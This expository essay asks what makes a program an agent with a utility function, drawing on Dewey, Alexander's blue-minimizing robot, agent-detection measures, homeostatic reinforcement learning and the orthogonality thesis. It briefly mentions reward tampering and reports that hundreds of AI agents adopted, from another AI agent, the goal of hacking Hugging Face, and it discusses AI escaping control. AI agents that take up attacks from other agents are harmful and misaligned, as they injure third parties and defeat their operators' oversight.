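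Dewey's result also matters for design. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes how researchers can try one strategy after another to stop a reward learner from tampering with its own reward, only for the problem to vanish once they switch to an observation-utility maximizer. But by Dewey's result every agent belongs to that class, including Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker, which fakes its own observations, so membership can't explain the difference. It helps if the agent uses its present utility function to judge a plan to tamper, and that function gives the plan a low score.

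### A narrower domain can rule programs out

Dewey's construction works because histories record everything the program does. During the dispute over his proof, a critic described a machine that receives offers of two items at a time. It picks A when offered A or B, B when offered B or C, and C when offered C or A. A utility function on the three items would need

$$U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A),$$

which is impossible. A function that scores each choice together with the offer has no such trouble. The critic thought that this merely copied the machine's rule into the function. Tyler replied that ordinary preferences need the larger domain as well, because someone who has just eaten a peanut butter sandwich may want jam next, and no function of sandwiches alone can express that.

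Both had a point. A larger domain lets us describe more preferences, but it also makes the claim that a program maximizes something rule out less. An invented example shows how much can depend on this. Three states lie in a ring, so that 1 leads to 2, 2 leads to 3, and 3 leads back to 1. At each step a program can stay where it is or move on, and our program always moves on. Let $U$ be a utility function on the three states, and let a policy's total score be

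$$V = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, U(s_t), \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1,$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later steps count for less.

Suppose the three utilities aren't all equal. Let $M$ be the highest, at state $m$, and let $b$ and $c$ be the utilities of the next two states around the ring. From $m$, staying forever scores $M/(1-\gamma)$, while moving forever scores $(M + \gamma b + \gamma^2 c)/(1-\gamma^3)$. The difference is

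$$\frac{M}{1-\gamma} - \frac{M + \gamma b + \gamma^2 c}{1-\gamma^3} = \frac{\gamma(M-b) + \gamma^2(M-c)}{1-\gamma^3}.$$

Neither $b$ nor $c$ exceeds $M$, and at least one is lower, so the difference is positive. A program that starts elsewhere reaches $m$ within two moves and would do better to stay there. Always moving is therefore never optimal. For example, with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and a discount factor of 0.9, staying in state 3 scores 20, while starting there and always moving scores about 10.4.

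If the utilities are all equal, every policy gets the same score, so always moving is optimal and so is everything else.

| What the function scores | Example | Is always moving optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| States, with unequal values | 0, 1 and 2 | No |
| States, with equal values | 1, 1 and 1 | Yes, and so is every other policy |
| Actions | 1 for moving, 0 for staying | Yes, and no other policy is |
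| Histories | Dewey's function | Yes, and no other policy is |

There are eight fixed rules for the ring, since a program can either stay or move in each of three states. Six of them are optimal for some unequal utilities on states. For instance, a program that stays only in state 2 is optimal if state 2 is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. The two exceptions are always moving and always staying. Always staying is never optimal when the utilities are unequal, because some state is followed by a better one, and a program there would gain by moving one step. The claim that a program maximizes some unequal utility on these states is therefore false for two of the eight rules. If we allow functions on histories, the claim is true for all eight, so we can't use it to work out which rule we have.

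The example also depends on what counts as a state. Suppose each move leaves the program's motor warm for one step, and we include the motor's temperature in the state. A utility function that assigns 1 to a warm motor and 0 to a cold one then makes always moving optimal. Unless we specify what a state includes, saying that a program has a utility function "over states" may not rule out any program.

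### The blue-minimizing robot

A utility function over outcomes in the world can fail to fit even a program that seems to have an obvious goal. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, the essayist Scott Alexander imagines a robot with a camera and a laser. It moves forward a little, scans the scene, and measures how much blue is in the image. If the amount passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires at the source of the blue, and then moves on. The program does nothing else. Someone watching the robot destroy one blue object after another would naturally say that its goal is to reduce the amount of blue in the world.

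Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object. The robot's camera picks up both, but the robot ignores the projector and fires through the hologram every time it enters the room. In his other test, someone fits the camera with a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow looks blue and blue looks yellow. The robot does nothing to stop them. Afterwards it fires at yellow objects, and it never corrects for the lens by aiming at whatever looks yellow.

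You could try to keep the idea of a goal by choosing a different one. Alexander's readers tried several, and one suggested a further test with a blue-tinted mirror.

| Supposed goal | Situation | What would serve the goal | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer blue objects | A hologram | Destroying the projector | Fires at the hologram |
| Fewer blue objects | An inverting lens | Firing at what looks yellow | Fires at what looks blue |
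| Less blue in the camera image | Any room with blue objects | Disabling the camera | Keeps sweeping |
| As many shots at blue as possible | A blue-tinted mirror | Holding its fire | Shoots itself |

Each new goal attributed to the robot fits the cases that prompted it and fails on the next one. Alexander compares this to overfitting, which means fitting a curve so closely to existing data points that it fails to predict new ones. The extreme case is Dewey's function, which assigns 1 to the robot's firing whenever its code would make it fire, so no test can refute it. Alexander calls the robot a "behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". If its builders wanted it to fight terrorists in blue uniforms, that goal was theirs. They wrote a rule that served the goal in the situations they expected, and the robot keeps following the rule in situations where it no longer serves that goal.

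Failing a test doesn't by itself prove that a system has no goal. Someone who really wanted to rid the world of blue might also shoot at a hologram if they had never heard of projectors. To rule out ignorance as the cause of the robot's failure, Alexander gives the robot a side module with human-level intelligence and teaches the module exactly how holograms work. The module understands that the shots are useless, but the laser keeps firing because the code that controls it takes no input from the module.

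Wei Dai, one of the readers, proposed a variant that makes the tests harder to interpret. His robot represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells. It predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and its utility function assigns negative utility to blue cells. This robot chooses its shots for their predicted results. It would still fire at the hologram and at yellow objects seen through the lens, as Alexander's does, so an observer who saw only the shooting couldn't tell the two robots apart.

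The two robots would behave differently if engineers improved what each one knows. If Dai's robot had a model in which the projector produces the blue cells, it would predict that destroying the projector removes more blue than shooting the hologram again, so it would aim at the projector. Alexander's robot could gain the same knowledge in its side module and keep firing at the hologram, because its actions don't depend on predictions.

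## What makes a program an agent with a utility function?

Alexander's robot and Dai's robot fire the same shots, but only Dai's chooses them for their predicted results. A definition of "agent" should explain this difference and help us find it in an unfamiliar program. We could look at how the program is built, whether assuming it has a goal helps predict what it does, or whether it would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

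Three programs will serve as test cases. A tax calculator takes a person's income and deductions and prints the tax due. A thermostat switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off otherwise. A chess engine looks several moves ahead, scores the resulting positions, and plays the move that leads to the best position it can force.

### How the program is built

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* sorts agents by what their programs use to choose an action. A simple reflex agent applies fixed rules to its current input. A goal-based agent has a description of the situations it should bring about and works out which actions would lead to them. A goal only separates success from failure, so it can't help an agent choose between a fast route and a safe one. A utility-based agent has a function that scores outcomes, which lets it trade speed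 against safety or weigh a likely small success against an unlikely large one.

The thermostat is a reflex agent in this scheme, and the tax calculator also follows fixed rules. The chess engine has to be utility-based because, in the opening, checkmate is too far ahead for its search to find. Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent covers anything that perceives and acts, even a pocket calculator, but they remark that calling a calculator an agent hardly helps anyone understand it.

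They also distinguish the utility function inside an agent from the performance measure, the standard its designers use to judge it. Every program can have a performance measure. A householder may judge a thermostat by comfort and fuel bills, though nothing in the thermostat represents either. When a program does contain a utility function, it can rank outcomes differently from the performance measure. A chess engine's designers want it to win, while its scoring function may mostly count pieces. If the engine captures a pawn but allows a checkmate just beyond the range of its search, its scoring function rates the capture well even though it loses the game.

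University of Central Florida's *Utilities and rationality*, a set of course slides, presents the same distinction as a choice for the programmer. The programmer can specify behaviour directly, with rules such as "buy milk, unless there is some already, or it is 2 a.m., or there is a hurricane", but the list of exceptions never ends. Alternatively, the programmer can specify how much milk, sleep and safety are worth and let the program work out the exceptions. The slides add that a perfectly rational agent need not represent utilities at all. For example, a table that lists the best move for every position in a simple chess ending plays perfectly without assigning a utility to any position.

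If we judge by design, the engine has a utility function and the table doesn't, even when they play the same moves. This criterion gives no clear answer for a trained neural network with no separate scoring part.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in ascribing beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He distinguished three ways of making such predictions. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the system's material make-up. From the design stance, we assume that the system will work as designed. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, decide what it believes and wants, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

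Assuming that a chess engine is trying to win makes its moves much easier to predict. Nobody could follow the currents through its circuits in time, but a good player who makes this assumption can often guess its next move. The design stance is enough for the tax calculator. We expect it to print the tax due under the law its programmers coded, and adding that it wants people to pay the right amount would not improve the prediction. The thermostat is a borderline case, since "it heats when the room is below 19 degrees" and "it tries to keep the room at 19 degrees" are about equally simple and usually lead to the same predictions.

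"Helps us predict" is vague. The amount of help may depend on whether the observer knows the code, and Dennett's account doesn't specify how much is enough. Two groups of researchers have tried to quantify the help.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, describe a system in two competing ways. As a device, it is a mapping from inputs to outputs. As an agent, it is a utility function together with the assumption that the system mostly picks the best action for that function. Let $M_d$ be the probability that the device descriptions, averaged together, give to the observed behaviour, and $M_g$ the corresponding probability for the agent descriptions. If the two kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

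$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}$$

Within each kind, the general version of the theory weights a description of $\ell$ bits by $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves its weight. This penalises the trivial utility function, which has to contain a copy of the program. If the device description takes 1,000 bits and the trivial function takes the same 1,000 bits plus 10 more, the device description starts with about a thousand times the weight. Observing the program's behaviour never changes that ratio, because both descriptions predict the behaviour equally well.

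The experiments took place in a small simulated maze with four coloured balloons, where the experimenters steered a triangle along various paths. A device could react only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, which allows about 280 trillion fixed rules. An agent had the goal of reaching a particular one of the four balloons, and it sometimes made mistakes. The calculation averaged over all possible error rates, so a system could count as an agent without acting perfectly.

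The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each kind of description assigned to the path. Lower is better, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
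| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct trip to the magenta balloon favours an agent over a device by about 940 to 1. The roundabout trip to the blue balloon favours an agent even more strongly, because that balloon is hard to reach by following simple reactions. On another path, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned away to the green one. With a single goal for the whole path, the agent description scored 92.1, worse than the device description's 64.5 (lower is better). When the researchers allowed the agent to change its goal occasionally, its score improved to 30.3, much better than the device's.

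The random path was classified as a device with probability 0.92. But assigning equal probability to each of the four moves would have scored 138.6, better than either description, so the 0.92 shows only that the device description fit the path less poorly than the other one.

In an informal discussion, Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case because its descriptions as an agent and as a device are about the same length. They also discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, the program that learned to play the board game Go, which can play well without looking ahead. Describing the network as a device would take a huge list of mostly apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes one line. The same reasoning favours describing a strong chess engine as an agent and the tax calculator as a device. A utility function that rewards the correct tax has to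 include the tax rules, and those rules alone already predict the calculator's output.

The choice of prior affects these results more than the short examples suggest. A device description may include a general planning program followed by a goal, so under the $2^{-\ell}$ weighting an agent's advantage can never exceed the penalty for describing the planner. Orseau and colleagues also consider a prior that penalizes slow computation. This prior penalizes devices, but not agents, for the time they spend planning, so everything may look like an agent. As an example of a possible correction, they suggest doubling the length penalty on utility functions, to $2^{-2\ell}$, but we couldn't determine by observing the system whether this is the right correction.

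### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they compare a utility function's predictions with blind guessing instead of with a rival description. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a policy $\pi$ and a utility function $U$,

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

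Here $D$ runs over the system's decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the system observes before a decision, and $|D|$ is the number of options. For each possible level of success at $U$, the set $\Pi_U$ contains the most random model policy that achieves it, so the only assumption about the system is how well it does. The formula takes the score of the model policy that best predicts the real one and subtracts the score from giving every option the same probability.

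In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, sees which of them holds a piece of cheese, and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Let $U$ be +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. With a single decision, the model policies choose each move with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{expected utility}}$, where $\beta$ says how reliably the model mouse pursues $U$. To match the real mouse we need

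$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}} = 0.8,$$

which gives $\beta = \log 2$, or about 0.69. The model's average log score is then $0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 \approx -0.50$. Guessing scores $\log \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.69$, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19.

| Chance of moving towards the cheese | Best $\beta$ | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $+\infty$ | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
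| 0 | $-\infty$ | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. This is because the model policies cover every attainable level of success, including those worse than chance, and a negative $\beta$ predicts the cheese-avoiding mouse perfectly. The equal scores make sense if the question is whether the mouse's success or failure at reaching the cheese is accidental, since a mouse that never runs into the cheese is plainly responding to it. That mouse also maximizes $-U$. MacDermott and colleagues point out that anyone who wants minimizers to count as negatively goal-directed can multiply the score by −1 whenever the policy does worse than random.

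Fitting $\beta$ also makes the score independent of the utility scale. If we fixed $\beta$ at 1 and doubled every utility, the perfect mouse's score would rise from −0.13 to −0.018, even though doubling a utility function doesn't change the preferences it describes. When $\beta$ is fitted, doubling $U$ halves the best $\beta$, so the predictions stay the same.

The highest possible score is the sum, over all decisions, of the natural logarithm of the number of options. For a thermostat that chooses between on and off, this is 0.69 per reading, and a utility function that favours a room near 19 degrees predicts its choices well enough to get close to that. A chess engine that has 30 legal moves on each of 40 turns could in principle reach about 136. It would score less in a game where many different moves lead to a win, because its moves are then harder to predict from the goal of winning.

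The tax calculator gets an awkwardly high MEG for utility functions on whether the tax return is correct. Its MEG for any utility function on the weather is zero, because it has no effect on the weather. But for each input, it prints the one amount that makes the return correct, just as the perfect mouse sees the cheese and makes the one move that reaches it. If the calculator can print 10,000 different amounts, it scores 9.2, far more than the mouse. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any deterministic policy has the maximum score for its own actions, so they recommend utility functions on other variables. This advice doesn't exclude the calculator, because the correctness of the return is a different variable from the printed amount, even though the two are closely linked.

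They tested the measure on a simulated traveller that had to cross a windy grid beside a cliff. When the goal was a single square, the best policy had a MEG of 37.8 for its true utility function. With three goal squares the MEG fell to 16.8, because more policies do well at an easier task, which makes success weaker evidence of aiming at it. When they used a search to find the utility function instead, the score stayed between 32 and 36 regardless of the number of goal squares. The traveller always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the function for which its policy was optimal.

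### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as anything could, but it isn't an agent by this definition because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. They use this example against Orseau and colleagues' definition, which considers only what a system actually does and may therefore mistake an accident for a purpose. They also object that when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already so short that mentioning a goal can't shorten it.

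Another example of the test involves a mouse on ice. The mouse chooses left or right and ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75. With probability 0.25, it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. Suppose the experimenters change the setup so that the cheese is on the right one time in ten, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese starts going left. It would also switch if the experimenters instead changed the ice so that the mouse usually slipped to the other side.

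To find out what the mouse is after, the experimenters cut the connection between its position and the cheese. When they hand out cheese wherever the mouse ends up, it stops adjusting to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. They also check that the mouse stops adjusting when its choices have no effects at all. A tax calculator that downloads the new tax rates every January fails this second test. It may seem to adapt, because its outputs change with the law, but it would download the rates even if its printouts were thrown away, so it doesn't change its outputs in order to bring anything about.

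A thermostat also fails, because it keeps its old rule if someone replaces the heater with an air conditioner. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that it then calls for more cooling as the room gets colder. Without the adjustment for sign, MEG would give this thermostat the same score as a working one, because the thermostat now picks the worse option as reliably as it used to pick the better one.

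Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat's designers would have built it differently had they known about the air conditioner. By their definition, the thermostat together with the process that created it is therefore an agent. They treat most trained policies the same way. A policy is fixed once training ends and won't adapt to new effects of its actions, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment. In their view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Under this wider definition, however, many things become part of an agent, such as a rock if a plumber cut it to fit the pipe, or a tax calculator if we include its programmers.

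Whether a chess engine passes the test depends on how it works. Suppose tournament organizers announce that knights now move like kings. An engine that looks up the rules in a file while it searches will play differently as soon as it has a file with the new rules. A network that maps positions straight to moves will keep playing by the old rules until someone retrains it. The first engine passes, provided we regard the new file as information for the engine and not as a redesign of it. Dai's robot would also pass, and Alexander's would fail.

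A program may contain several agents. In a common reinforcement learning design, one component, the critic, estimates how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, takes the action with the highest estimate. Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies these as two agents with different utilities, because the critic adjusts its estimates to be accurate and the actor adjusts its choices to those estimates. If the modeller leaves out the critic's variables, the procedure finds a single agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues accept this description as correct but less detailed.

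The proof that the procedure finds exactly the right agents relies on strong assumptions. Every agent must choose optimally in every situation and always break ties the same way. The experimenters must be able to impose any relationship between variables and make the agents aware of it. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure can still detect decisions, but it may also identify some that aren't there.

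MacDermott and colleagues, who were inspired by Kenton and colleagues' work, object that its answer depends on how the modeller labels the variables. The modeller must say which are ordinary events and which are "mechanisms", meaning standing facts about how events depend on each other. A modeller can draw the same mouse and cheese with or without mechanisms, and the procedure finds an agent in only one of the drawings. MEG needs no such labels, comes in degrees, and is easier to compute. But it describes a system only in circumstances where someone has observed it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that computing MEG after interventions like those Kenton and colleagues use may solve this.

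| Test | Tax calculator | Thermostat | Chess engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Fixed rules | Fixed rule | Contains a utility function |
| Agents and devices | Device | About even | Agent |
| MEG | High for a correct return, zero for the weather | High for room temperature | Can be high for winning |
| Causal test | Agent only with its programmers | Agent only with its designers | Agent if it searches under rules it can receive |

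### A property of the program or of the description?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure is objective. They think a score measures how well a formal model fits a system and gives no evidence of an underlying goal. They imagine MacDermott and colleagues' mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every path is then equally good for getting cheese, so the measure can't distinguish a mouse that is desperately searching from one that is wandering about. In another version, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Its choice then "affects" the outcome only if the modeller treats the two routes into the hole as different outcomes.

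MEG is zero in the grid without cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that all behaviours there are equally goal-directed, but MacDermott and colleagues interpret a low score as a lack of evidence, which seems right because the mouse has no chance there to show what it wants. The example does show a limit of watching a system in one setting, since the experimenters can't find out that a hungry mouse would run to cheese unless they put some in the grid.

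Rajcic and Søgaard's problem of granularity is harder. A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. It may want the cheese now or be willing to wait. Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell a goal from a slightly more specific version of it, and the traveller by the cliff shows that this ambiguity can arise even in a small simulation.

Looking inside the system may not settle the matter either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's numerical settings which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance, and they conclude that many different settings can serve the same goal. The experiment is weak evidence about agents, because its networks only sorted points into groups and never acted. Rajcic and Søgaard also allow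 that a different kind of program might have succeeded.

A MEG score depends on a model, but once we have fixed the candidate utility functions, the variables and the environment, anyone can repeat the calculation and find that the 80% mouse scores 0.19. Speed is also a matter of fact once we have fixed a frame of reference. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge the dependence in their subtitle, "A Relative Definition of Agency", and call their result a subjective probability. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful tools if researchers state the assumptions behind them and use them in suitable settings. The part of their objection that still stands is that someone has to choose the candidates, and the tax calculator shows how much can depend on that choice.

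Further experiments can narrow down what the mouse wants. Replacing the cheese with olives would show whether any food will do. But as Levine notes, behaviour alone can't separate goals from beliefs, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of the two. A mouse that goes right may want the cheese and believe it is on the right, or want to avoid the cheese and believe it is on the left.

If we know an agent's goal, we can work out its beliefs from its choices. In Levine's example, an agent chooses between two treatments, and its utility is whether the patient recovers. Which treatment works depends on a hidden condition. Experimenters vary the probability of that condition, tell the agent the new probability, and record the probability at which it switches treatments. At that probability, the two treatments must have equal expected utility for the agent, which gives an equation for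 how effective the agent believes they are. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that extends this method to whole causal models, for agents that respond well to a large family of such changes.

Levine thinks that calculators and compilers have no goals and that the goal belongs to the person using them. He thinks this is less and less true of AI agents that browse the web, write and run code, and carry out long projects. When such an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. By his account, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and they got that goal from another AI agent, not a human. An observer who considered only the operators' goals would not have predicted the attack.

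## How arbitrary can a utility function be?

In the common short account, a utility function can score anything, such as how close a body is to its natural balance, how many smiles there are on human faces, or how many paperclips there are in the universe. This may mean that agents can want anything, so that a highly capable machine could care only about paperclips. It may also mean that observers could attribute many different utility functions to the same agent without its behaviour ever proving them wrong.

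### Staying at 37 degrees

Body temperature doesn't look like something to maximize, since too much is as bad as too little. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, handle this by measuring distance from a set point. If $h_i$ is the current value of a bodily variable and $h_i^*$ is its set point, the animal's drive is

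$$D(H) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n}$$

and an outcome that changes the body's state from $H$ to $H + K$ earns a reward of

$$r = D(H) - D(H + K).$$

If temperature is the only variable, with a set point of 37 degrees and $m = n = 1$, warming from 35 to 36 cuts the drive from 2 to 1, so it scores 1. Warming from 37 to 38 scores −1. If $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the drive is the square of the distance from the set point, so warming from 35 to 36 scores 3 and warming from 36 to 37 scores 1. This fits the fact that food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal.

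The reward depends on a change, but the animal's goal is to be in a certain state. Adding up the rewards with a discount factor $\gamma$ shows how these fit together:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t D_{t+1}$$

The animal can't change its starting drive $D_0$, so if $\gamma$ is below 1, it collects the most reward by keeping its drive low, as if its utility function assigned $-D$ to each state. Without discounting, the total reward depends only on the animal's drive at the start and end. An animal could cool from 37 to 30 degrees and warm up again for a total of 0, the same as if it had stayed at 37. With a discount factor of 0.9, the cooling gives a reward of −7 and the recovery one step later adds only 6.3, for a total of −0.7.

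An agent with this goal can also learn to act in advance. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, animals received a cue and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature became smaller. On the ninth day the animals received the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. The simulated agent learned the same response to the cue because that response kept its temperature closer to the set point.

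The formulas work equally well with any set point, not just 37. An animal with a set point of 20 would score 1 for cooling from 37 to 36, and it could use the same learning ability to cool itself to death. Natural selection explains why animals don't have that set point.

### Can a capable agent want anything?

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reason can find the means to an end but can't set our final ends, the ones we pursue for their own sake. He thought that beliefs alone, even beliefs about what is good, don't move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. Bostrom (2012) defends a related claim about artificial agents in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. An extremely intelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on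 the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain in the usual way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational, but Bostrom's argument requires only that such a man could be very good at arranging for his pains to fall on Tuesdays. Similarly, there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, but a machine might plan very well without understanding them, so the thesis can be true even if Hume was wrong.

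Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less competent won't stay competent for long, and one that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't function intelligently on any reasonable timescale. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complex to use.

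He then argues that anyone who denies the remaining thesis for some goal, such as making paperclips, must believe that no training or evolution could ever produce a capable agent with that goal. They must also believe that a human society would fail to build one even with a million years, vast resources and a threat of destruction to motivate it, and that a well-resourced society that was itself highly motivated to make paperclips couldn't make them.

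These beliefs are hard to accept, although the one about the society is weaker evidence than it looks. A society that makes paperclips to avoid destruction has survival as its final goal and paperclips only as a means. Its success would show that a capable system can pursue paperclips, but not that it can value them for their own sake. Under Armstrong's informal test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. This test doesn't distinguish a final goal from a means to one.

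The thesis is easiest to defend for a machine whose utility function is a separate piece of code. Its builders could replace a function that counts paperclips with one that counts smiles, and the planning code would work with either. Armstrong recognizes that neural networks and people aren't built this way, so he adds other arguments. One of them starts from the fact that human goals already range from those of saints to those of serial killers. If we could build machines as capable as people, he argues, we could presumably give them any goal that a person has ever had.

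### Limits on what an agent can value

Some utility functions have no upper limit. A paperclip maximizer can always raise its score by adding another paperclip, whereas a body that is already perfectly balanced can't improve its score. Without an upper limit, expected utility can fail to rank actions. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1/2 chance of a prize worth 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of one worth 4, a 1/8 chance of one worth 8, and so on forever. Each prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. An agent that computes infinity for two different actions can't use the totals to choose between them.

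*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) shows that an agent can't avoid this problem by refusing to gamble. The agent in the paper sends a number $k$ to an unknown environment and receives a number back. It gives a positive probability to every computable rule that fits what it has already seen. The probabilities can shrink as the agent goes down its list of rules, but they must stay above some positive computable function.

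Let $B(x)$ be the largest number that any of the first $x$ programs on the list returns for the input $k$. No computable function $F$ can exceed $B$ at every $x$. If one did, some program on the list would compute $F(p)$ from its own position $p$ and return it. Then $B(p)$ would be at least $F(p)$, which contradicts the assumption.

If the utility function is computable and unbounded, de Blanc can construct rules whose utilities grow as fast as $B$. Infinitely many of these rules have utilities so large that multiplying each by the rule's probability gives at least 1 in absolute value, so the sum does not converge for any input the agent hasn't tried. A computable utility function therefore works for this agent only if it is bounded, in which case the expectation is always finite.

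The paperclip maximizer could instead have the bounded function $u(n) = n/(n + 1{,}000{,}000)$, where $n$ is the number of paperclips. More paperclips would always score higher, but the score would never reach 1. This change affects which gambles the agent takes. An agent that maximizes the expected number of paperclips would give up a guaranteed million for a 1% chance of a billion. With the bounded function, the guaranteed million scores 0.5 and the gamble only about 0.01, so the agent would keep the million.

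de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, suggests that a bound may be the simplest solution, but he also lists others. The agent could consider fewer possible environments, or its utility could depend on something other than its perceptions. It could even have an unbounded utility function with finite expectations if that function were uncomputable, though it would then be unable to calculate its own utilities.

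The economist Robert Aumann wanted a bound for a different reason, which *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarizes. If utilities are unbounded, then for any chance, however small, there is a prize so good that you should risk a long and happy life for that chance of winning it. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) keeps unbounded utilities by using hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes. A half chance of playing the St Petersburg gamble is then worth half as much as playing it for certain. But if a prize has the infinite value $\omega$, any real chance of winning it, however small, beats the St Petersburg gamble. This violates continuity, one of the four axioms of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

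The agent must also have the concepts that its goal requires. Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* gives the example that animals unable to do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty as mathematicians do. The example concerns understanding a goal, which doesn't require knowing how to reach it. A mathematician can want a proof of a conjecture, and be able to recognize one, without any idea how to find it. So one reader's objection, that people often have goals they can't achieve, doesn't count against Taylor's example.

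The utility function must also be something the agent can compute or approximate. A chess engine, for example, estimates its chances of winning by counting pieces. A machine that maximizes smiles needs a way to recognize a smile. If its method also counts smiles in photographs, printing photographs may be easier than making people happy.

### Objections to orthogonality

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, criticize an argument with two premises. The first is that machines may become far more intelligent than people and escape our control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which says that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The argument concludes that these machines may have goals that lead them to destroy us. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think that "intelligence" has a different meaning in each.

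We imagine machines that surpass people at everything as having general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to think about and revise their goals. Someone brought up to count sand grains could decide that this was a waste of a life. The orthogonality thesis, however, is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach whatever goals one has. Müller and Cannon doubt that this ability alone would make a machine dangerous. Computers already play chess and Go better than any person, but a chess program has no information about the world beyond the board.

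People often reconsider a goal because it conflicts with another one. A person who counts sand grains may stop because they also want friends or a more interesting life. A machine with no other goals would have nothing to weigh against counting, even if it could examine its goal perfectly. Müller and Cannon would need to show that general intelligence supplies some further standard for judging goals, and people's revisions of their own goals don't show this. The chess program is harmless because its knowledge and actions are so limited. A planner that understood the rest of the world could affect it without ever questioning its goal. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Haggstrom, 2021) also concludes that the argument for existential risk survives their criticism.

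Taylor objects to a stronger version of the thesis, which says that building an intelligent agent to pursue a given goal adds no difficulty beyond the computational difficulty of the goal itself. She takes this to imply that the shortest code for the agent is about as long as the code for its intelligence plus the code for its goal. She thinks agents don't generally divide into these two parts, because the concepts an agent uses to state its goals change as it becomes more intelligent.

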